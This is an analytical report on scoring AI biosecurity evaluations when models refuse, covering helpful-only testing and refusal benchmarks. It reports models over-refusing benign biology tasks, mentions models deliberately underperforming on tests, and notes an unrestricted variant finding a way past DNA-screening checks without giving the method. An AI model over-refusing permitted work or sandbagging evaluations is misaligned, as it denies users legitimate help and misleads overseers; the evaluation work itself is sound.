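The Cybench count treats a run as a refusal only if the run failed. This doesn't affect a score that counts refusals as failures, but it would badly distort a score that excludes refusals, because only failures could be removed from the total. GPT-5.6 Sol had 106 refusals in 117 runs and solved 9.4% of all runs. GPT-5.5 had 7 refusals and solved 94.1%. These figures imply that each model solved essentially every run that did not count as a refusal, so excluding refusals would give both a score of about 100%.

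### Five partial answers

A small change in labelling can move all three scores. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and clearly refuses 20. In the other five, it says it is refusing but gives enough of the answer to earn half a mark.

| Treatment of the five replies | Refusals-as-wrong | Refusals-as-right | Refusal-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 62.5/100 = 62.5% | 82.5/100 = 82.5% | 62.5/80 = 78.1% |
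| Refused | 60/100 = 60% | 85/100 = 85% | 60/75 = 80% |

Labeling the five replies as refusals lowers the first score, because they lose their half marks, and raises the second, because they get full credit. The refusal-corrected score also rises, because the five had earned less than the model's average. If a developer applied an 80% capability threshold to the refusal-corrected score, whether the model reached it would depend on how these five replies were labeled.

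The gap between the first two scores also grows from 20 to 25 points. The bounds on the missing answers are therefore only as reliable as the labels, and an evaluator who is unsure about some replies should calculate the scores twice, once counting those replies as refusals and once counting them as answers.

### Output limits and prompt format

The test's settings can change the number of refusals before anyone labels a reply. DeLeeuw gave 75 biology prompts to Gemma 4 E2B, another small Google model. The model refused 65 when the prompts included the standard markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, and none when they didn't. It also refused none when replies were limited to 80 tokens. DeLeeuw tested only one small model, and large commercial models may well behave differently, but an evaluator could easily check for the same effect.

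A token limit can also cause a response to be mistaken for a refusal. If a model uses all its tokens on reasoning, the evaluator may receive an empty reply, and software that doesn't check why the reply ended could record it as a refusal. Reflection AI allowed up to 65,536 tokens per model call, which should make this less common.

The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model hedges or refuses. When DeLeeuw used category labels to describe 22 hazard-related topics to Gemma 2, the model hedged on every one. Given 100 explicit prompts on hazard-related topics, it refused 67 and answered 33. An evaluator who counts hedging as refusal would report that explicit wording reduced refusals from 100% to 67%, while one who doesn't would report an increase from zero to 67%.

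Evaluators can mistake an answer for a refusal because of a stray symbol. The standard prompt for three of SecureBio's knowledge tests, including VCT, specifies the reply format "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where $LETTERS stands for the chosen options. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the grading software treated their selections as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before grading. Without that correction, an evaluator who treated missing answers as refusals would have excluded or credited replies that contained a clear choice.

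### What to publish for re-scoring

To calculate all three scores, readers need the number of runs, the number of refused runs, and the points earned in the other runs. Evaluators should also publish the points earned in refused runs, because these are not always zero in tests like ABLE. Separate counts of provider blocks, model refusals, partial answers, empty replies and unfinished runs would let readers apply a different definition of refusal.

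A table with one row per run would be better still. Each row could give a question number, the date, the provider's code, each judge's label, the points earned and whether the reply reached the output limit. The table would contain no question or answer text, so SecureBio could publish one even for its private tests. Readers could compare models on shared questions or check whether a model refused a question in one run and answered it in another.

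Readers also need the definition of a refusal, the phrase list or judge's instructions, the output limit and the prompt format. Evaluators who check their method against human labels should report missed refusals and false alarms separately. In the test by Quan and colleagues, phrase matching produced many more errors of one kind than the other, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

The final labels and analysis code for *RefusalBench* are in a public repository. Marshall and colleagues share their data on request with organisations that have a record in AI safety research, which is reasonable when the replies may contain hazardous detail. Evaluators who can't publish the replies should at least store them securely, so that they can relabel them if someone finds a fault in the judge or proposes a better definition of refusal.

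## Testing a version of the model that does not refuse

Some evaluators try to avoid the dispute over how to score refusals by testing a model that almost never refuses, because the scoring rule then hardly matters. They ask the developer for a helpful-only model, or at least for access with the provider's filters switched off.

The argument for testing a version that does not refuse is strongest in safety testing. SecureBio asks developers for versions without filters or safety training so that it can measure what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives a similar reason for letting trusted testers use a model without safeguards. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and one group could use Claude with its safeguards removed.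 If that group had used the ordinary version, the trial might mostly have measured how often Claude refused.

### What each change removes

Switching off the provider's filters stops them from blocking requests or responses but does not remove the model's refusal training. The model can still decline, give a safe completion, or refuse and then do part of the task, as GPT-5.5 did in SecureBio's protein-design tests with its filter off.

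How much this helps depends on where the refusals come from. LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, whichever harness it ran in. Switching off xAI's filters would therefore prevent very few of them. When a task involved a toxin, for example, Grok's response depended on what the work would produce, so it helped neutralise the toxin but refused to redesign it.

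GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern in a version of LatchBio's refusal test that presented the tasks as an exercise in biosecurity evaluation. In the Pi harness, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused another 20%, for a total refusal rate of 60%.

Of every 100 tasks, the filter blocked 40, and GPT-5.5 refused 20 of the 60 that reached it. With the filter off, the refusal rate would fall to 20% only if the model refused none of the blocked tasks. If it refused them at the same rate as the others, the refusal rate would fall from 60% to about 33%. The true figure could be higher, since the filter probably blocked the tasks that looked most hazardous.

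A helpful-only model is meant to have no trained refusals, but in practice some remain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but an evaluator still has to check for such cases. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of an earlier check, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, some from a helpful-only version, for signs of refusal or low helpfulness. A model that deliberately underperforms gives wrong answers without visibly refusing, so removing refusals does not guarantee that a test measures the model's full ability.

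When a helpful-only model works as intended, it provides the number that every scoring rule has to assume, which is the share of refused questions that the released model would have got right. Let *H* be the helpful-only model's score. If it refuses nothing and has the same ability as the released model, *H* is the full-answer score from earlier, C/N + *p̄* × R/N, so

*p̄* = (*H* − C/N)/(R/N).

In the invented example at the start, the released model got 60 of 100 questions right and refused 20. If its helpful-only version scored 72%, the released model could have correctly answered 12 (60%) of the 20 questions it refused. Counting refusals as wrong would then give a score of 60%, which is 12 points too low, and counting them as right would give 80%, which is 8 points too high. The refusal-corrected score of 75% would be 3 points too high.

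### GPT-5.6 Sol and the screening task

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the choice of version can matter. Before OpenAI released Sol to a small group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026, it gave SecureBio a version it described as representative of the launch model, along with a "railfree" variant of that version. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for the whole assessment.

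Even with no filter, the launch candidate refused outright to attempt an ABC-Bench task on getting past DNA suppliers' checks. The railfree variant got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task. In the large majority of attempts, it found a known way past one commercial screening program, although SecureBio thinks the method would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice.

None of the three scoring rules could have revealed this from the launch candidate's replies. Like the earlier models that refused every Screening Evasion sample, it gets 0%, 100% or no score, depending on the rule. A model that could not do the task would get the same three results if it also refused every attempt. Counting refusals as right gave the score closest to the model's actual ability in this case, but only because the model happened to be good at the task.

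The comparison assumes that the two versions are about equally skilled. Results from ReproBAIT, another SecureBio test, offer some support for this. In that test, an agent tries to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. SecureBio reports that Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 85% for the railfree variant. Both versions were willing to do this test, so a larger gap would be likely if removing the refusals had greatly changed the model's skill.

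The railfree variant's record is harder to interpret because it beat only the models that had attempted the screening task. SecureBio notes that other leading models with safeguards also refused the task, and a railfree version of one of them might have done better. Ranking models on a task like this requires a helpful-only version of each.

Switching off the filters was enough for some of the other tests, including the knowledge tests on which the launch candidate set records. On the protein-design tasks, the launch candidate did at least as well as any other model when it did not refuse. But it refused the highest-level planning steps, and an inexperienced attacker may need the most help with planning.

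SecureBio's biologists also held open-ended conversations with the railfree variant. They judged that it could give experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, though a person still had to make up for its limited judgement. In the April assessment of GPT-5.5, by contrast, SecureBio had struggled to identify the limits of the model's virology knowledge because the model refused so often.

### Which developers use helpful-only models

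Anthropic and OpenAI both test helpful-only models for biology, but they use them on different tests.

Anthropic's September 2026 card covers one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is the public version, and Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic also tested an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy saved partway through training. It used this snapshot mainly for CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Refusals were likely to lower scores in expert red-teaming, trials with human participants and the automated CB-1 tests, so several of the published scores come from the helpful-only snapshot. The automated tests for CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, used the final version of Mythos 5.1.

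Anthropic doesn't publish results with and without refusals side by side for the CB-1 tests. On VCT, for example, it gives Mythos 5.1 a single score of 0.58 without identifying the version tested. Elsewhere, the card states that all the evaluations in that part used the final snapshot, which contradicts its account of the helpful-only testing. Readers therefore can't work out how much refusals would have lowered any of the scores.

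OpenAI has been comparing versions for longer. Its 2024 system card for o1, an early reasoning model, gave results from before and after safety measures. For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI used a helpful-only model on tests for its "Critical" biology threshold, which covers help for experts developing highly dangerous new threats. It explains that it has trained its models to refuse many requests in this area. It published results for both versions on three of the four current tests.

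| Test | Astra | Helpful-only model | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus and its host's DNA ring (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only model did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third. Neither version came close to a threshold, so using one rather than the other did not change OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI published both sets of results, so readers can check this.

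For the lower "High" threshold, which concerns help for novices, OpenAI counts refusals as successes instead. It did this for Astra on all four tests, but doing so moved the model past the threshold only on the Gryphon test, raising its score from 63.3% to 90%. On a 60-question test, that means 38 right answers and 16 refusals or safe completions. Astra would have had to get 10 of those 16 right to reach the 80% mark of 48 right answers.

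OpenAI could have looked for a more direct answer by giving the same 60 questions to the helpful-only model it already had. It may have done so privately, but the card gives only the original and credited scores. OpenAI attributes the large jump in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training, and a helpful-only result could reduce the uncertainty about that explanation.

Anthropic uses a helpful-only model to test help with known weapons and the final model for its automated tests on novel ones. OpenAI does nearly the reverse, publishing helpful-only results for novel threats and making an assumption about refusals for known ones. Both choices are defensible, since the tests differ in how often they provoke refusals, but the difference makes the companies' results hard to compare.

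It is less clear whether Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta test helpful-only models. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) compared what eight AI companies had published about their biology tests. They judged Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's tests of Llama 4 less comprehensive than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and they knew of no information from xAI about whether it had run any. They recorded whether each company described its tests and results, but that does not establish whether it used a helpful-only model. All three companies have also released newer models since then. Whether xAI uses a helpful-only model matters a great deal, because testing Grok 4.6 with only the filters off would leave nearly all of its refusals in place.

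### Access for outside evaluators

The most practical objection is that few people can run such a test. Ho and Berg point out that outside evaluators may not get access to even the ordinary version of a new model before release, and that a company may see little reason to involve them when it can test the model itself. A helpful-only model is even harder to obtain, with good reason, because it is the version most useful to an attacker.

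An evaluator's access can vary even with the same developer. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026. The filters were off, but refusals still limited what it could conclude about the protein-design tasks. When it later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it also had a railfree variant. Anthropic says it lets outside evaluators test versions with safety training, without it, or both.

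Academic researchers usually have to work with the public version of a model. Okonkwo and colleagues could look at how other models answered the MedQA questions that Fable 5 missed, but this gave only indirect evidence of what Fable 5 knew. Testing a helpful-only version would have given much better evidence, and almost the only evidence on RareBench, where Fable 5 refused nearly everything.

A developer can run an outside benchmark on its own helpful-only model and publish the score. OpenAI and Anthropic both run VCT themselves, so that test would need no new arrangement. But readers have to trust the company. Ho and Berg observe that a company could have an incentive to test too little or understate its findings, because a high score can bring extra safety requirements.

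Outside evaluators can avoid part of this problem without a copy of the model by sending questions to a version that runs on the developer's computers. Because the developer might see the questions, SecureBio keeps the solutions to its private tests secret, forbids companies to train on any part of its tests, and holds back a separate set of tasks to check for leaks. It also names the versions it had for each evaluation and says publicly when its access was inadequate. Other evaluators could easily copy that last practice, which would help readers interpret a missing or doubtful score.

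Researchers can try to remove refusals from a downloadable model, for example by training it further or changing its internal activity. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* found that the different reasons for declining are partly linked inside a model, so removing refusals can have side effects. The altered model might guess where it would previously have answered "I don't know", and on a multiple-choice test some of those guesses would be right.

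These replies make helpful-only testing possible for more people, but most published comparisons will still include models that nobody outside the company can test without refusals, so they will need a rule for scoring refusals.

### Differences in skill

The helpful-only version may also differ from the released model in more than its willingness to answer. Developers may take it from an earlier point in training or train it further to remove refusals, and either could change its skill.

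The Astra results suggest that this concern is real. The helpful-only model scored 0.35 on the human protein test, compared with 0.40 for Astra. Removing refusals can't by itself make a model worse at questions it already answered, so the lower score must come from a change in skill, some other difference between the versions, or chance. Anthropic reports similar doubts about its own helpful-only model. Its red-teamers found errors of scale as large as tenfold, as well as yields and doses that were guesses. Anthropic saw some of these problems in the final Mythos 5.1 too, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version.

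A small difference in skill between the two versions can greatly distort the estimate for the refused questions. In the invented example, the helpful-only version scored 72%, which implied that the released model could have answered 60% of its refused questions correctly. If the helpful-only version were slightly less skilled and scored 69%, the same formula would give (69 − 60)/20, or 45%. The 3-point loss on the whole test becomes a 15-point error on the refused questions because the formula divides the loss by the refusal rate. If the released model had refused only 5% of the questions, the same loss would have caused a 60-point error.

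The evaluator can get a better estimate by comparing the two versions question by question. Suppose the helpful-only version's 69 correct answers include 12 of the 20 questions that the released model refused and 57 of the 80 that the released model answered. The released model got 60 of those 80 right. Adding the helpful-only version's 12 correct answers to those 60 gives a score of 72%. The helpful-only version got three fewer of the 80 right, so it may also have done slightly worse on the refused questions than the released model would have, although a gap of three could easily be chance.

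Developers rarely publish results on individual questions for both the version that refuses and the version that does not. With only the two overall scores, a reader can see roughly how far apart the versions are but can't tell how much of the gap comes from refusals and how much from differences in skill.

The difference between the helpful-only snapshot and the final model matters most when a score is near a threshold. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long-form virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of them. If that score came from the helpful-only snapshot, a two-point difference in skill could put the final model below 0.80. This would not change the safeguards, because Anthropic already treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

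If a helpful-only model is less skilled than the released one, its score may also understate the released model's risk. An attacker who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) would be using the more skilled released model. Safety assessors should therefore test both versions and take the higher result on tasks that both will attempt. OpenAI did this for the human protein test and reported the higher score in its results table.

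### What a scientist will receive

A helpful-only score is a poor guide for someone choosing a laboratory tool. On the screening task, the railfree variant of GPT-5.6 Sol set a record, while the launch candidate did nothing. A company testing its own DNA-screening software could have a legitimate use for such a task, but the launch candidate would not help.

Switching off only the filters doesn't solve this problem, because ordinary users have the filters on. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with only the filters off and declined to draw a clear conclusion about how accurately the model would refuse in deployment.

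A defender of helpful-only testing can reply that it was not meant to answer the scientist's question, which requires a test of the product. An evaluator can run both tests. SecureBio says it tests a version as close as possible to the one users will get, including its safeguards, and also asks for a version without them.

This reply is convincing as long as the evaluator clearly labels which version of the model produced each score. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol gives the scores of the "strongest reported configurations" on four knowledge tests and says that either Sol or its railfree version set the highest scores on several benchmarks. A reader of the summary cannot tell whether the 68.4% reported for Sol on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test came from a model anyone can buy.

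Some scientists can also use products between these two extremes. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards to people who pass its life sciences verification, and OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to approved organisations. A virologist using one of these products would probably get more answers than the public version's score suggests and fewer than a helpful-only model would give. The virologist needs a score and a refusal rate for that product, both measured with its filters on, to know what to expect.

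## Measuring refusal separately from ability

A virologist choosing between products needs a refusal rate as well as a score, because the score alone can't separate ability from caution. Suppose a model would get 90% of a test right if it answered every question, but it refuses a third of them regardless of difficulty. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 60%, the same as a model that refuses nothing and gets 60% right.

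Publishing the refusal rate beside the score distinguishes these two models, but it doesn't show whether the first was right to refuse. Judging that requires a test in which refusing is correct on some prompts and wrong on others. Three such tests for biology appeared in 2026.

### Three tests of refusal

Fifteen specialists wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt passed three rounds of expert review. Of the 398 that a model should refuse, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, such as how to get around DNA suppliers' checks, and a model should refuse them for everyone. The other 149 concern dual-use research, and a model should answer them only for verified scientists. The remaining 144 prompts are harmless. Some cover ordinary biology, and others, such as a question about how to distinguish antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection, come close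 to a dangerous subject.

Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but the share of high-risk prompts they answered varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on both sets and answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts. SecureBio later ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones.

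*RefusalBench* (unrelated to a 2025 benchmark of the same name) has 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins on a computer, grouped in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same kind of task but name different targets. The benign prompt names a human protein. The borderline prompt names a protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use prompt names a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. If a model refuses only the dual-use prompt, the target must be the reason, because the task is the same. Across 19 models, the strict refusal rate, which counts outright refusals and evasions but not partial answers, ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

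In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the test that LatchBio ran on agents, one of the 61 routine tasks is a request for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One of the 46 hazardous or "red-team" tasks is a request for help producing a protein whose sequence is in an attached file. The agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by examining the file.

| Test | Systems tested | Refusal rates where the test favours refusing | Refusal rates where it favours answering |
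|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 52 models | 5.6–96.4% | about 0–24% |
| *RefusalBench* | 19 models | 0–100% (dual-use) | 0–91.5% (benign) |
| *BioSecBench-Refusal* | 16 combinations of model and harness | 1–62% (red-team) | 7–74% (routine) |

The red-team results depend on ability as well as caution. An agent that helps to make the toxic protein may be too permissive, or it may not have recognized the protein. When LatchBio asked agents only to judge whether each task was safe to accept, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they had to do the work. The small increase suggests that the agents usually failed to find the hazard even when looking for it, although provider blocks left few cases to study. Judging well what to refuse requires some knowledge of biology, so no test can completely separate caution from ability.

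### Why the refusal rate misranks models

A model's overall refusal rate combines refusals that protect people with refusals that only obstruct research. *RefusalBench* therefore compares models on Youden's J, a measure common in medical testing. Here J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often.

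The table gives results for seven of the 19 models. The last column comes from a separate set of 15 prompts that explicitly seek a harmful result and have no protective purpose.

| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | Explicitly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
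| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

Refusal rate alone is a misleading measure of how careful a model is. Kimi K2.6 has the highest rate, but it refuses work on human proteins almost as often as work on toxins. Grok 4.20 refuses about half as often and has the highest J of all 19 models. The refusal rate also rose from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but mostly because Opus 4.7 refused more benign prompts. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, and of the 23 prompts that it mostly answered and Opus 4.7 mostly refused, 21 were benign.

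J has its own weakness, because it depends on which prompts a model is expected to refuse. The effect is clearest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose J is 0.13 when the formula uses the dual-use prompts. Gemini refused 96% of the explicitly harmful prompts, and using those instead raises its J to 0.92, well above the 0.67 of Opus 4.6. The choice between the two models therefore depends on whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, which are framed as legitimate research. Gemini also gave partial answers to 64% of the dual-use prompts. A strict refusal rate counts these as answers, whether they withhold the dangerous part or only add a warning to it.

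### Over-refusal depends on the prompts

The three tests differ widely in how often models refuse legitimate biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes over-refusal as a problem in only a minority of models. GPT-5.5 answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but it refused 58% of the benign prompts in *RefusalBench* and, in one configuration, 44% of LatchBio's routine tasks.

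The most likely explanation is that the tests involve different kinds of help. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual, while the other two tests require the model to design something or carry out an analysis. A low over-refusal rate on BioTIER is therefore more informative for a student than for a protein engineer. Some of LatchBio's routine tasks also have dual-use aspects, so a cautious developer might defend some of those refusals.

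Even within BioTIER, the average refusal rate can hide a problem concentrated in one type of prompt. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused 23.7% of the harmless set, the equivalent of about 34 prompts. These refusals clustered among the 60 harmless prompts that come close to dangerous subjects. If all of them were in that group, the model refused more than half of those 60 prompts and none of the ordinary biology questions.

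### What triggers a refusal

Most refusals in LatchBio's test came from provider filters, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* attributes the pattern of refusals to surface wording. If that is right, leaving out the refused questions might cause little selection bias, as long as a question's wording is unrelated to its difficulty.

The correlation of 0.91 between the refusal rates on routine and red-team tasks is weak evidence for the wording explanation. It compares overall rates across 16 configurations, so it doesn't show which tasks each one refused. Six of the ten models also appear twice, in different harnesses, so the 16 points aren't independent. The higher refusal rate on the more alarmingly worded routine tasks is better evidence, but the two sets contain different tasks. A direct test would reword the same task and check whether the model still refuses, and none of the three benchmarks includes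 one.

*RefusalBench* offers some evidence against the simplest version of the wording explanation, in which a filter searches only for the names of dangerous organisms. When the target was an ordinary human protein, its four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Such a filter could not produce this difference. With borderline pathogens, the same models refused 35% of requests to write analysis scripts and 100% of requests for every other kind of task. *RefusalBench* acknowledges that words associated with design could still trigger the refusals.

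Of the Claude models' 2,223 strict refusals, 99.8% had the same reason label, "safety policy". *RefusalBench* interprets this as a sign of standard templates instead of case-by-case reasoning. However, its procedure automatically gives that label to blocked replies, without asking the judges who label other refusals. Most of the Claude refusals seem to have been provider blocks, so the shared label is mainly evidence of where the refusals came from.

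A filter's effect on a model's score depends less on whether it reacts to words or to meaning than on whether the questions it blocks differ from the rest. Even a filter that reacts to words tends to block particular subjects, since "pathogen" appears mostly in questions about pathogens. Suppose 40 of a test's 100 questions concern pathogens, and a model would get 60% of those and 80% of the others right. Its score with every question answered would be 72%. If a filter blocks half of the pathogen questions at random, the model gets 12 of the remaining 20 right and 48 of the other 60. Its refusal-corrected score, which counts only the answered questions, is then 60/80, or 75%. This is 3 points too high, even though the filter did not select pathogen questions by difficulty.

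An evaluator can correct this by scoring each subject separately and weighting each score by the number of questions asked in that subject, including those the model refused. In the example, 40% × 60% + 60% × 80% gives 72% again. This method only works if the model answers some questions in every subject. The Claude models refused every borderline prompt in seven of the eight task types, so a test made up of such prompts would leave almost no answers to score.

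How often a model itself refuses also seems to depend on the task. With its biology filter off, GPT-5.5 almost never refused SecureBio's questions about high-risk pathogens but often refused SecureBio's protein-design tasks. Selection bias therefore remained a problem only in the protein-design test.

Models also differ in what they refuse. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the scripting prompts in *RefusalBench* and 57% of those on structure prediction. Three of the Claude models refused about 48% of scripting prompts, a rate at least 20 percentage points lower than for design prompts. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. The evidence suggests that refusals are concentrated in particular subjects and kinds of task, so the effect of wording on refusals is not a good reason to assume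 that a refusal-corrected score is fair.

### Who decides what a model should refuse

A refusal test has to specify which prompts a model should refuse, and experts disagree about which those are. In *RefusalBench*, one dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds to a toxin made by *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and refusing it raises a model's J score. LatchBio's cobra toxin task also asks for molecules that bind to a toxin, but LatchBio counts a refusal as a refusal of routine research. Either request could be a step towards an antidote. The two tests treat these refusals differently because *RefusalBench* classifies prompts by official lists of organisms and toxins, while LatchBio took its routine tasks from published research.

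Whether a model should refuse can also depend on the user. A model that refuses all 398 of BioTIER's hazardous prompts and answers the 144 harmless ones responds correctly to every prompt if the user is a member of the general public. But 149 of the hazardous prompts are dual-use, and the model should answer those for a verified scientist. For that user, the same model would answer only 144 of the 293 prompts it should answer, or 49%.

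In one BioTIER theme, most of the 52 models answered every prompt, although the benchmark's experts had marked all of those prompts for refusal. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot and withhold the theme's name for safety. They may well be right, but a developer could reply that it had considered the subject and judged it harmless. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the safeguards have a gap or the developer disagrees with the experts.

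*BioSecBench-Refusal* labels each task with details such as its biosafety level and type of risk, so that developers can set their own standard for how much a model should refuse. This avoids imposing one view, but without a standard of its own, the benchmark can't show that any model refuses too much or too little.

It is more useful to report the clear cases separately from the disputed ones. Few people would object to marking a model down for helping with explicitly harmful requests or for refusing to explain immunology. The dual-use prompts can then have their own refusal rate, which readers can judge as good or bad depending on who will use the model. There need to be many clear cases, however. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the explicitly harmful prompts in *RefusalBench*, and 15 prompts are too few to show much difference among those eight.

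### Models that refuse everything

Pooling all of BioTIER's prompts into one score makes a careful but useful model look barely better than one that never answers. BioTIER's experts want 398 of the 542 prompts refused, so a model that refused everything would score 73%. GPT-5.6 Sol would score only about 75%, assuming its 66% refusal rate applies across all 398.

A balanced score solves this problem by averaging the scores on the two halves of the test. A model that refuses everything or nothing gets 100% on one half and 0% on the other, for a balanced score of 50%. Sol gets (66% + 99%)/2, or 82.5%. The balanced score equals (1 + J)/2, so it is J on a different scale.

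Even with balancing, a model can succeed by a shortcut. BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and less practical than its hazardous ones, so a model could do fairly well by refusing long, practical requests. Matched prompts, as in *RefusalBench*, remove that shortcut because the task stays the same, but a simple filter that searched for the names of listed organisms and toxins could still get a J close to 1. The same filter would do badly on LatchBio's red-team tasks, where the hazard is in an attached file. Ruling out all these shortcuts therefore requires more than one kind of test.

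### The demand for one number

Models that behave very differently can have nearly the same balanced score, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to rank dozens of models. Sonnet 4.6's balanced score on BioTIER is 86.4%. In July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the hazardous prompts. If it answered about 98% of the harmless ones, its balanced score was 85.8%, almost the same as Sonnet's, even though it answered about seven times as many hazardous prompts.

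Which of two such models is better depends on how common hazardous requests are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.6's refusal rate was 18.3 percentage points higher than Grok 4.20's on dual-use prompts and 30.3 points higher on benign ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is hazardous and the models refuse at the same rates as in the test. For every hazardous request, Opus 4.6 would refuse about 303 more legitimate requests than Grok, and its chance of refusing the hazardous one would be 18.3 points higher. Opus is the better choice only if answering a hazardous request does more than about 1,650 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one (303/0.183).

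Help with a pandemic pathogen might easily be that harmful, but help with a possible antidote would not be. Neither J nor the balanced score accounts for how harmful or how common hazardous requests are. An evaluator who publishes a single number should therefore state the weights used to calculate it. Reporting both rates, as in "refused 66%, answered 99%", takes hardly more room.

SecureBio also stresses that a model can get better at refusing dangerous prompts without giving fewer useful answers. When Gemini began refusing more of the hazardous set between May and July, its answers to the harmless set barely changed. Separate rates for the two sets show this improvement, whereas an overall refusal rate would also have risen if Gemini had started refusing ordinary biology.

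### A format for reporting scores

An ability test like VCT still needs a scoring rule even when a separate test measures refusal, because the refusal test can't supply the answers missing from the ability test. The ability test's report also needs to show what happened to every question.

The simplest way to do this is to start with the shares of correct, wrong and refused replies, which add up to 100%. Take the invented model that got 60 of 100 questions right, got 20 wrong and refused 20. Suppose 12 of the refusals were provider blocks and the evaluator can repeat the test with the filter off. The model then gets nine of the 12 blocked questions right, gets one wrong and refuses two. The report could look like this, with safe completions counted as refusals.

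| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 69% |
| Wrong, including abstentions | 20% | 21% |
| Refused | 20% | 10% |
| – provider blocks | 12% | 0% |
| – model refusals | 6% | 8% |
| – safe completions | 2% | 2% |
| Refusals-as-wrong score | 60% | 69% |
| Refusals-as-right score | 80% | 79% |
| Refusal-corrected score | 75% | 76.7% |

An assessor can use the breakdown of refusals to see how much might change with different access. Switching off the filter narrows the gap between the first two scores from 20 points to 10, and narrowing it much further would require a helpful-only model. A scientist using the public product needs only the first column.

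For GPT-6 Astra on the Gryphon test, this format would show that the model got only six of the 60 questions wrong, and would add a refusal-corrected score of 38/44, or 86%. A reader who sees only the original score of 63.3% might think Astra got more than a third wrong.

Above the table, the evaluator should state the model version, the test dates, the harness, the type of account, whether the filters were on and any standing instructions given to the model. Standing instructions can change refusal rates substantially. *RefusalBench* tested five models with four alternative instructions, including one to refuse when in doubt. Refusal rates varied by less than 7 points for each of the two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for the three models from other developers. Refusal rates can also change over time. GPT-5.5's rate on BioTIER's hazardous prompts fell from 67% to 52% between May and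 July.

Evaluators could adopt most of this format without new testing. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio stated the dates and the filter setting, separated provider blocks from model refusals on ABC-Bench, and gave scores both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out. Adding the refusal rate to the score that counts refusals as zero gives the score with refusals counted as correct.

The two rates from a refusal test belong beside the table if the evaluator ran the refusal and ability tests under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates do not meet this condition because SecureBio ran the ability tests before release with the filters off, and ran BioTIER, the refusal test, after the limited release, presumably with the filters on.

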